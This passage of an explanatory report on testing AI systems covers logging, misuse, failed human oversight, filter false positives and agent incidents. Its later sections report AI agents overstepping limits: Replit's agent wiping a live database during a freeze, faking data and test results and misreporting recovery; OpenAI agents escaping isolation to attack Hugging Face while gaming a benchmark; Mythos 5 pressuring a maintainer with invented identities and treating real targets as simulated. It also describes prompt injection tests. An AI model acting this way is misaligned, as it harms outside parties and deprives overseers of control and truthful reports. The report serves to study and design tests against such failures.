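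For most high-risk systems, the Act describes the purpose of the logs and leaves the details to the provider. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition. Their logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Such a log would have helped investigators with several of the wrongful arrests described earlier, although the required entries don't include the software's version.

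Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Arkansas began using its algorithm in January 2016, and the lawsuit came a year later. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of the first cuts by then. Organisations should base the retention period on how long people usually take to discover the harm and complain, which may be several years for benefits decisions.

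Keeping logs for longer increases the risk to privacy. A home care log contains diagnoses and details of who needs help to wash, and an agent's log may contain a user's private messages. Removing names gives limited protection because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes still identify people. A leak of the logs would itself be an incident. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator.

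One compromise is to keep some records longer than others. The version, date, result and approver reveal relatively little, so an organisation can keep them for years under a case number. It can encrypt the full input, restrict who may open it, and delete it sooner. Once the input is deleted, staff could still identify the software and the person responsible, but they couldn't rerun the calculation. The team can measure the effect of this loss by repeating the reconstruction exercise without the full inputs.

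## Harm without a malfunction

In many recorded incidents the software did not malfunction, so even good logs would not reveal a fault. One record in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 describes scammers who reportedly cloned the voice of a Washington man's daughter and extorted $13,000. Developers want voice-cloning software to sound like the real person, so software that can fool a parent would pass an accuracy test.

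Three of the mechanisms described earlier can cause harm without a malfunction, and each needs a different test. They are misuse, failed human oversight and unsuitable use, which CSET calls integration harm.

| Kind | What happens | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user turns a system to a harmful purpose that its developer did not intend | Safeguard testing: ask for harmful things and see what the system does |
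| Failed human oversight | A person who should catch a wrong output accepts it | A trial of the person and the system together, with planted errors |
| Unsuitable use | The system does its job but causes damage in the setting where people put it | An impact assessment with the people affected |

Failed oversight usually begins with a wrong output, but an organisation that adds a human reviewer already expects some errors. If its software is right 98% of the time, it may pass an accuracy test, and the organisation still won't know whether its reviewers will catch the remaining errors.

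### Borderline cases

Some incidents fit more than one kind. In September 2026, according to the OECD's monitor, New York authorities shut down 12 websites that distributed deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people. The monitor lists this as misuse, but many apps that make such images have no other purpose, so they are harmful by design. Li and colleagues found that every "nudification" tool identified in reports was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. The same image can therefore count as harm by design on the part of the app's developer and as misuse of the underlying model.

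NarxCare, a US tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse and overdose, is on the border between failed oversight and unsuitable use. Its maker says the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. CSET reports that doctors afraid of losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, so some patients in real pain can't get their medication.

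CSET counts NarxCare as failed oversight because doctors don't overrule its score. But a more careful doctor often wouldn't have prevented the harm, since a doctor may know the score is wrong and still be afraid to ignore it. Training doctors would do little about that fear, so testing also needs to cover the legal setting in which they use the score.

### How much of the record is misuse

The AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 records from May to July 2026. Atherton classified 27 of them as scams and impersonation and 12 as synthetic sexual abuse, which together make up 26% of the total. In Atherton's roundup for the previous three months, the same two groups made up 33 of 109 records, or 30%.

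These shares look low beside the 57% of 2025 incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributed to malicious actors. Much of the gap arises because Atherton files political fakes and other misuse of people's identities separately. Adding those two groups brings the total for May to July to 76 records, or 51%, although at least two of those records describe a chatbot's mistake about a genuine image or video. TechRound reports that Cybernews found deepfakes in 179 of 346 incidents from 2025, or 52%.

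One AI Incident Database record covers a romance scam that allegedly used voice cloning to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over the scam in September 2026.

People can misuse an AI system even if it doesn't generate content. TikTok sometimes removes a video automatically once enough users have reported it. According to CSET, trolls used this to silence creators from minority groups by coordinating reports against their harmless videos. The penalties grew with the number of reports, even when TikTok's review found that a video had broken no rules.

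### Testing safeguards

A developer can't test what future users will intend. For example, a fraudster and a bank's security team might both type the same request, asking a chatbot to write an email in which the bank tells customers to confirm their passwords. The fraudster might send that email to strangers, while the security team might use it to train staff.

The developer can test how the system responds to a harmful request. CSET separates the question of whether the system can do the harmful task at all from the question of how well it does so compared with existing tools. Red-teaming suits the first question, and benchmarks and experiments suit the second. The comparison matters because blocking a voice-cloning feature achieves little if free software clones voices equally well.

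Safeguards also block legitimate users. Suppose a voice-cloning service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them from fraudsters. If its filter blocks 95% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the legitimate ones, it blocks 95 fraudulent requests and 1,998 legitimate ones each day.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

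About 95% of the requests the filter blocks are legitimate, even though it looks excellent. Some of these may come from people who are losing their speech to illness and want to preserve their voices. Testers therefore need a set of harmful requests and a set of legitimate ones that look similar, and should report the share of each that the filter blocks.

CSET argues that making a system impossible to misuse would often leave it barely useful. That is plausible for systems that write emails and computer code, where harmful and harmless requests look alike. It is much less plausible for requests to undress people in photographs, because a general image generator can block them and lose very few legitimate uses.

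Sometimes a developer can check for consent instead of intention. A voice-cloning service could require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before it copies the voice. Testers could then try to get past this check with old recordings or a clone made with another program.

Many misusers in the incident records seem never to have had to get past a safeguard. Li and colleagues recorded malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents, but a failed safeguard in only 13 and a successful adversarial prompt (wording designed to make a system misbehave) in 19. Even if all of those involved malicious use, at least 166 other malicious-use incidents had neither recorded. Journalists may not have known how the users did it, or the systems may have had no relevant safeguard. Testers should therefore start by asking the system directly for something harmful, before trying to get around its safeguards.

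Testing one request at a time would still miss the attack on TikTok's creators, because each report looked normal on its own. Testers would have to submit false reports as a group and count how many it takes to remove a harmless video.

### The English test

The best-known case of failed oversight began with real fraud. In February 2014 a BBC documentary showed organised cheating at two UK centres for an English test that many visa applicants took. The cheating included hired stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the US organisation behind the test, then used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on recordings under different names.

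The software flagged 88% of the recordings, not 97% as CSET reports, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). The 97% figure is the share of UK tests that ETS finally classed as invalid or questionable.

| Stage | Tests |
|---|---|
| Taken worldwide, 2011 to 2014 | 66,471 |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 (88%) |
| Flags that two human listeners confirmed | 33,735 (58% of flags) |
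| Flags that the listeners rejected | 24,729 (42% of flags) |
| UK tests finally classed as invalid | 33,663 (58% of UK tests) |
| UK tests finally classed as questionable | 22,476 (39%) |
| UK tests cleared | 2,222 (4%) |

The corrected figures make the listeners look better, as they show listeners who rejected two in every five flags. But a rejection rarely cleared the person who took the test, because ETS could still class the result as questionable, for example if the same centre had many invalid results. People with questionable results had to take another test and attend an interview if they wanted to extend their visas.

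Nobody knows how many innocent people ETS accused. An expert for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for visas, put the error rate well below 1%. The expert assumed that the software was wrong 2% of the time, as in a trial on a different ETS exam, and that the listeners then removed most of its mistakes. An expert for the National Union of Students thought the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were. ETS had not run a pilot or used a control group for this test.

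The National Audit Office concludes that large-scale cheating was likely, so the high number of flags doesn't prove that the software was broken. Courts convicted 25 people involved in the fraud, and 92% of the invalid tests had speaking scores at the level of a fluent speaker. But the office also found about 100 invalid tests with speaking scores too low for study in the UK, which would be odd if hired experts had taken them.

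The Home Office's oversight was worse than the listeners'. It sent five officials to visit ETS, none of them an expert in voice recognition, and revoked visas for two years before commissioning an expert opinion. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, though some may have left for other reasons. The BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022) reports that the Home Office kept trying to remove people even though it knew of flaws in the data.

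### Automation bias and anchoring

CSET suspects that automation bias and anchoring influenced the listeners. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. For example, a doctor who would have put a patient's risk at 20% sees a score of 60% and settles on 50%.

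The listeners rejected 42% of the matches, so they didn't approve everything, but automation bias may still have influenced them. They might have rejected 60% if they hadn't known that software had made the matches, and there is no way to tell without a control group.

Having the system explain its recommendations may not help people spot bad ones. According to CSET, experiments have found that explanations make cognitive biases worse in some cases. One possible reason is that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer look well supported.

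Results for training are also mixed. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it more, but CSET reports that people who know more can distrust it too much and make less accurate decisions. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a training course would have the same effect. CSET considers the problem unsolved, which is a good reason for an organisation to test its staff with and without the explanation or course it plans to use.

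People do catch some errors. In February 2026 a sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient, for whom extra fluid can be dangerous. A clinician stepped in and prevented the harm. A hospital could use a similar case in a simulation to find out how often clinicians miss such errors, which a single incident can't show.

### Trials with planted errors

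In a planted-error trial, the tester mixes cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work. The system's output is wrong in some of these cases. The tester counts how many of the wrong outputs the reviewer accepts, then removes the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

ETS could have recorded volunteers, paired recordings of different people, and told its listeners that the software had matched them. If the listeners had wrongly confirmed none of 300 such pairs, their true error rate on similar pairs would probably have been below 1%. That would have been much better evidence than the Home Office had. The trial would also have needed some genuine matches, to identify listeners who rejected every pair.

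To measure automation bias, the tester can hide the software's verdict for a random half of the pairs. Suppose listeners wrongly confirm 2% of the pairs when they don't see a verdict and 8% when the software reports a match. The verdict then causes about three-quarters of the mistakes in the second case. To measure anchoring, the tester can ask reviewers for their own estimates, show them the system's, and measure how much they change their estimates.

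The trial should resemble the real job. ETS began with 19 experienced assessors, who worked intensively, and brought in about 70 more people to handle tens of thousands of recordings. Listeners with an hour for each pair would probably have done better. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, because people pay more attention when they expect a mistake every few minutes.

Outside pressure on doctors is harder to reproduce in a simulation. A doctor in a simulation can ignore a NarxCare score without risking their licence, so doctors might oversee the score much better in the trial than in a real clinic. A hospital could also interview doctors about when they feel free to overrule the score, and compare their real prescriptions with what independent doctors would have prescribed.

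### Starbucks and the accurate forecast

Starbucks's scheduling software assigned shifts by predicting how busy each shop would be. CSET reports that schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, so employees struggled to plan their lives outside work.

Better predictions would not have solved this. If the number of customers varies from day to day, a more accurate forecast could make shifts even less regular. The software was designed to save the company money, and nobody had given enough weight to employees' need for predictable hours.

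CSET treats the harm from Starbucks's scheduling software as unintended, because the company is unlikely to have installed it to cause hardship. It classes online shops' alleged rigging of search results to favour their own products as harm by design. Outsiders can rarely be sure what a company intended, but testing how the schedules affect employees would be equally useful whether or not the harm was intended.

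### Gunfire detection in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a shot came from, a person at the company checks the recording, and police then send officers. The company claimed 97% accuracy across its customers from 2019 to 2021, but nobody had tested that figure independently.

ShotSpotter created a lot of extra work for Chicago police. Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, estimate that officers responded to about 70 alerts a day, which took roughly 75 hours of their time. While officers were searching for evidence of a shooting, they couldn't answer other emergency calls.

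Chicago installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, a few at a time, between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares could therefore compare changes in districts that had just received sensors with changes over the same period in districts without them. Once a district had the sensors, officers responding to the most urgent emergency calls took about one minute (23%) longer to set off and almost two minutes (13%) longer to arrive. They were also about 9% less likely to make an arrest. The figure for setting off is the most reliable, because about 45% of the arrival times were missing.

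New police support centres opened around the time the sensors were introduced, which makes it harder to isolate the sensors' effect. However, the delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if the alerts were taking officers away from other calls.

Better accuracy would not have removed the delay, because officers also have to investigate real shootings. The sensors may also have done some good. Topper and Ferrazares cite an estimate that people report only 12% of gunfire, and they found weak evidence that emergency calls about guns involved fewer injuries.

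The city switched the sensors off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that, in areas the sensors had covered, police responded to urgent calls not involving gunshots 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the change than in the six months before. Response times also improved in the rest of the city, but by less, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026).

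SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this comparison ignores the seasons. The objection is serious, because the comparison sets spring and summer against autumn and winter, and the sensors were in some of Chicago's most violent neighbourhoods, where summer is especially busy. Response times there might have fallen by more than elsewhere even if the sensors had stayed on. Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, told councillors that it was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The earlier study is much stronger evidence that the system slowed the police down.

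### Impact assessment with affected people

An impact assessment is an attempt to predict how a system will affect people in a particular setting before anyone commits to using it. The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk uses. CSET recommends consulting the people affected, who often know about consequences that a developer would miss. Starbucks, for example, could have learned from its baristas how much notice parents need to arrange childcare.

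Consultation produces a list of worries, and the tester then has to find a way to measure each one.

| System | People affected | Worry | Measurement before full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduling | Shop employees | Unstable hours and pay | Run the software on last year's sales and calculate each employee's weekly hours and notice |
| Gunfire detection | People with other emergencies | Longer waits | Compare response times in trial districts with those in districts without sensors |
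| Gunfire detection | Residents near the sensors | Unjustified searches | Count police stops near alerts and how many produce evidence |
| Opioid risk score | Patients with chronic pain | Loss of medication | Compare prescriptions before and after for patients whose condition has not changed |

WTTW News reports that Chicago agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby.

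The organisation should decide in advance what result would make it change or abandon the system. Otherwise it can consult people, record their objections and carry on. Starbucks could have set a minimum notice period and a limit on how much anyone's hours could change from week to week, then calculated what these would cost. Chicago could have measured response times in its first few districts before installing sensors in the rest.

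Impact assessments won't predict every effect, and CSET recommends them without measuring how often they prevent harm. But a requirement that covers only accuracy is sure to miss this kind of problem. When Chicago asked companies to propose a replacement for ShotSpotter, it required coverage of the whole city and reports within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. A system could meet these requirements and still delay other emergency calls more than ShotSpotter did, because it would cover a larger area.

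### Is model evaluation the wrong focus?

CSET argues that testing and fixing models will not be enough, especially when oversight fails or a model is used unsuitably. The cases above support this. Testing the models alone would not have shown that Chicago lacked spare officers or that American doctors were afraid to overrule a score.

CSET also claims more broadly that the risk of harm depends only weakly on how capable a model is. It cites incidents involving simple, single-purpose systems. These incidents show that simple systems can do harm, but we can't tell whether they do so more or less often than advanced systems without knowing how much each kind is used. Capability clearly matters for some kinds of misuse. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, became practical only when software could produce a convincing voice.

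AI failures were also the most common mechanism of harm in CSET's random sample. Tests of a model or the software around it could have found many of these failures, so moving most of the effort away from such tests would be a mistake.

The best argument for model evaluation is that a single improvement can protect users of many apps. If a developer runs a model on its own servers and improves a safeguard, every app that uses the updated model gets the improvement at once. That would explain how the estimated share of harmful chatbot replies about self-harm, described earlier, could fall so sharply within months. A hospital that trains its reviewers well protects only its own patients, and it has to train each new employee.

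A filter that wrongly refuses medical questions will refuse them in every clinic app that uses it, so developers need to test legitimate requests as carefully as harmful ones.

Developers also can't update or recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. This matters a great deal for sexual deepfakes because many of the known tools for making them rely on open-source models. Developers of such models therefore have to test for this misuse before release.

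## Agents that cause damage without an attacker

Some AI incidents, unlike voice-cloning fraud, involve nobody who intends harm. For example, a coding agent with legitimate access can wipe a company's database during routine work, though neither its user nor an attacker asked it to. Tests for attacks and misuse don't trigger this failure, so it needs its own tests.

If an agent deletes a company's customer records, this could be any of at least four kinds of failure.

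| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| No-adversary failure | The user asked the agent to tidy up the database, and it deleted live records |
| Prompt injection | An attacker hid an instruction to delete the records in an email that the agent read |
| Misuse | A departing employee told the agent to delete them |
| Ordinary software fault | The agent gave the right command for a test table, but a bug applied it to the live one |

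An ordinary software fault usually recurs when a tester repeats the same steps, but an agent given the same request ten times might delete records only once. A single run without damage is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

Some cases resemble prompt injection. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* discusses one in which a user told an agent to do a job but not to post anything externally. The job's instructions called for posting, and the agent posted. This was not an attack, because nobody had planted the instruction to cause trouble, but the agent made the mistake that attackers rely on by putting text in its task above an explicit order from its user. Two of OpenAI's published rules for its models apply here. The user's explicit instruction takes priority, and a model that is unsure should ask before doing anything costly or irreversible.

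### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The app and the database both ran on Replit, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

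Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, and SFist (2025) reports that it was under orders to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still ran unauthorised commands and wiped the live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, as the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records.

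This was possible because the agent could still change live systems during the freeze. Fortune describes the freeze as intended to prevent any such changes, but it was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. If Replit had removed the agent's write access for that period, the same commands would have failed.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. It was wrong, and Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. But the AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". The entry dates from the day after Lemkin reported the deletion, so it probably reflects early coverage. Anyone relying on it would overestimate the incident's severity, though Lemkin did lose time and, for a while, his data.

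Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test databases from live ones and made rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. The separation is the more useful change because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" doesn't help testers, because an agent's account of itself is unreliable evidence.

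### A registry of agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* describes a catalogue with fields for how agents fail, which the general databases lack. It holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

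The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered it, as with Replit's deletion. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists that leak as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Each record also belongs to one of four disclosure classes, which describe how the event became public.

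| Disclosure class | Meaning | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Somebody observed a real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | Something went wrong with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Somebody reported a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | Researchers showed that a failure was possible | 86 | 3 |

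The 92 safety failures include agents running destructive commands and publishing things nobody had told them to publish. Harm followed in 87 of them (95%), but this doesn't mean that 95% of all such failures do harm, because harmless mistakes rarely become public.

Fewer than half of the 92 cases concern agents like Replit's. In ten of them, the agent didn't take the harmful action itself. Judging by the registry's breakdowns, 44 of the other 82 involved physical machines, such as vehicles and robots, that don't run on generative AI. In the remaining 38, a generative system acted without an attacker, and harm actually occurred in 34 of these. These 38 cases are the most relevant to someone testing a coding or office agent, and there are few enough to read individually.

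### What attack-only tests miss

The researchers compared their records with InjecAgent, a widely cited set of prompt injection tests. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacker goals, which gives 1,054 cases. In every case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the tester checks whether the agent follows it.

All 1,054 InjecAgent cases require an attacker, and none resembles the 92 safety failures. An agent could ignore all 1,054 malicious instructions and still delete a database because it misread "clean this up". The cases also cover only three of the registry's 12 types of system: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). This breakdown is less certain, because InjecAgent runs on a generic test program and the researchers had to decide which real product each tool resembled.

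InjecAgent was designed to test for injection, so this comparison is not a criticism of it. The comparison also covers only one benchmark in detail. Another benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 ordinary tasks alongside its 629 security cases and checks what the agent changed. The ordinary tasks have no attacker, but they mainly measure whether the agent can do its job. Few agents would fail them by causing damage unless a task also gave the agent a realistic opportunity to do so.

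### Why 24% is not a risk estimate

A generative system acted in 336 of the registry's records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. The 24% is a share of published records, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to cause harm.

The share also depends on who publishes. One independent security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without them the share would be 31%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 19% without any agent becoming safer.

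Harm also appears to rise steeply with autonomy. In the registry, an assistant acts during a request the user started, and an approval-gated agent needs confirmation before an important step. A semi-autonomous agent takes several important steps by itself within a task a user gave it. A fully autonomous agent keeps running and acting with nobody checking.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
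|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Realised harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Real attacks and safety failures | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 52 (31%) | 33 (56%) |

The last two rows are almost the same. Most records about assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found, which rarely involve harm, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents describe failures in real use. Among the safety failures alone, harm occurred in 16 of 17 cases with semi-autonomous agents and 13 of 16 with fully autonomous ones, so the rise in harm with autonomy disappears. When the researchers adjusted the whole catalogue to give each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure classes, the shares of records involving harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These figures are uncertain because some rest on only one or two records.

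The researchers' labeling method may also exaggerate the pattern. They label each agent by the independence it showed in the event, regardless of what its maker advertises. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show him every change first, but it acted without approval, so the registry lists it as semi-autonomous. An agent that skips an approval step its user asked for can therefore be left out of the approval-gated group, which makes approval look safer.

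Giving agents more autonomy may well be dangerous, since an agent that has to ask before deleting something gives a person a chance to say no. To measure the effect, a tester would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the approval step.

The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it could benefit if buyers thought existing tests leave gaps. This matters most for the labels, which required judgement. One person assigned or settled them, and a second reviewed them all but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The researchers marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself acted. Leaving these out only lowers the share of harm among records in which an agent acted from 33% to 32%. The finding about InjecAgent doesn't depend on these labels, since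 anyone can check that its cases all contain an attacker's instruction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did damage while the company was running a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

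Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the weakness they were meant to exploit was not exploitable, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

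Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A model can damage another company's systems without being released, so testing that starts when a developer prepares a release would have come too late here.

METR's account is the best available, but OpenAI chose the period it covers, and that period excludes a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact confidential material, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and used AI agents for much of the work, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore approximate, but an error of a few dozen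 would not change the implications for testing.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. It ran agents through a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs the agents also acted against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

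| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so this was a near miss. AISI concedes that in several cases only an alert human prevented harm.

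AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought it necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

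The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it through general security monitoring on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the exercise could have caught it up to three days earlier. AISI's cyber tests no longer include open internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Both July incidents happened during hacking exercises, and at UK AISI the usual filters were off, so the results can't show how often an agent would do this while booking travel or fixing a website. AISI still thinks the incidents matter outside testing, pointing out in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

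### When a model treats real people as part of a test

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but later experiments suggest that it was not just harmlessly confused. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in a simulation and found that the model gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

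Anthropic reached a similar view after four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems, all during hacking exercises from one supplier. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had called their surroundings a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic replayed that run with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

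In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with a similar name, and assumed it was the target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Clear information about what is off limits can therefore help with some models, although Lemkin's clear instructions didn't help him.

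Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that any of this was likely. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. It has since added one. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

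### OpenAI's reporting scheme

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with reports on six cases from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that agents made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission, and hid mistakes from the people in charge of them. All six cases arose while the systems were still in development. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI is introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

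The scheme came after outside researchers revealed on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted it had known about the episode and not made it public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company also said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

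These reports should be useful to testers because they come from the company that has the logs and can cover failures that hurt no one. Few news articles have either advantage. But OpenAI still decides what to publish, and the wiki case shows that it has sometimes chosen not to. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. That would be a considerable improvement, since companies have a clear incentive to play down their own failures.

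### Tests that need no attacker

For tests without an attacker, the registry's researchers suggest giving the agent an ordinary task and changing one of four things: the work itself, the agent's permissions, the state of the system or the means of recovery.

| What changes | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Clear out the old accounts", with no definition of "old" | The agent deletes accounts without asking which ones |
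| Permissions | The agent has to correct a spelling mistake, but its login can also delete the database | It uses access that the task doesn't need |
| State | A code freeze starts halfway through, or a live database replaces the test one | It carries on as before |
| Recovery | The latest backup is missing, or the restore command fails | It deletes data without checking the backup, or reports a recovery that never happened |

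Test instructions should sometimes conflict, as they did when the agent posted externally against its user's wishes. Some should also be given long before the agent has a reason to break them, because a test that gives an order only one step earlier won't show whether an agent still follows it after 200 steps. Lemkin's agent had been free to make changes for days before the freeze.

Some test tasks should have no permitted solution, so that the only right answer is to stop and explain why. The July incidents suggest that agents are more likely to break rules when they can't succeed within them. Since AISI's agents also broke rules when a solution was available, the test set should also include solvable tasks. A person should check each solvable task by solving it in the intended way, so that a task that can't be solved isn't counted as solvable.

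The tester should judge each run by comparing the system before and after to see which records disappeared, which files changed and which messages went out. The tester should check the agent's final report separately. An agent that claims to have restored 500 records when the database contains none has failed, even if it did everything else correctly. A false report can do further damage, as it might have if Lemkin had believed that his data was gone.

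An agent that asks permission before every action would pass all of these tests but be useless. Some tasks should therefore require a deletion that the user has clearly described, and the tester should record how often the agent completes them and how many unnecessary questions it asks.

Each task needs many runs. Mythos 5 behaved acceptably in 34 of its 43 runs at AISI, so a tester who ran the exercise once would have had about a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten runs, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 10%. If an agent misbehaves only once in 35 runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, a tester who does ten runs still has about a 75% chance of missing the problem.

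Testers should count a harmful action as a failure even if the agent first wrote that it was probably in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. Anthropic is more cautious about applying results from simulations to the real world, which is reasonable when estimating how often such behaviour occurs. But models have made the same remark while connected to real systems, so the remark can't show that an agent would have behaved better outside the test.

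These tests should not expose anyone outside the organisation to harm. For most office and coding tasks, a copy of the company's systems with invented customers, and passwords that work nowhere else, is realistic enough. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Before each session, a person should also try to reach outside systems from inside the test environment, because the supplier wrongly told Anthropic's models that no connection existed. If several agents run at once, the same person should check that they can't reach each other.

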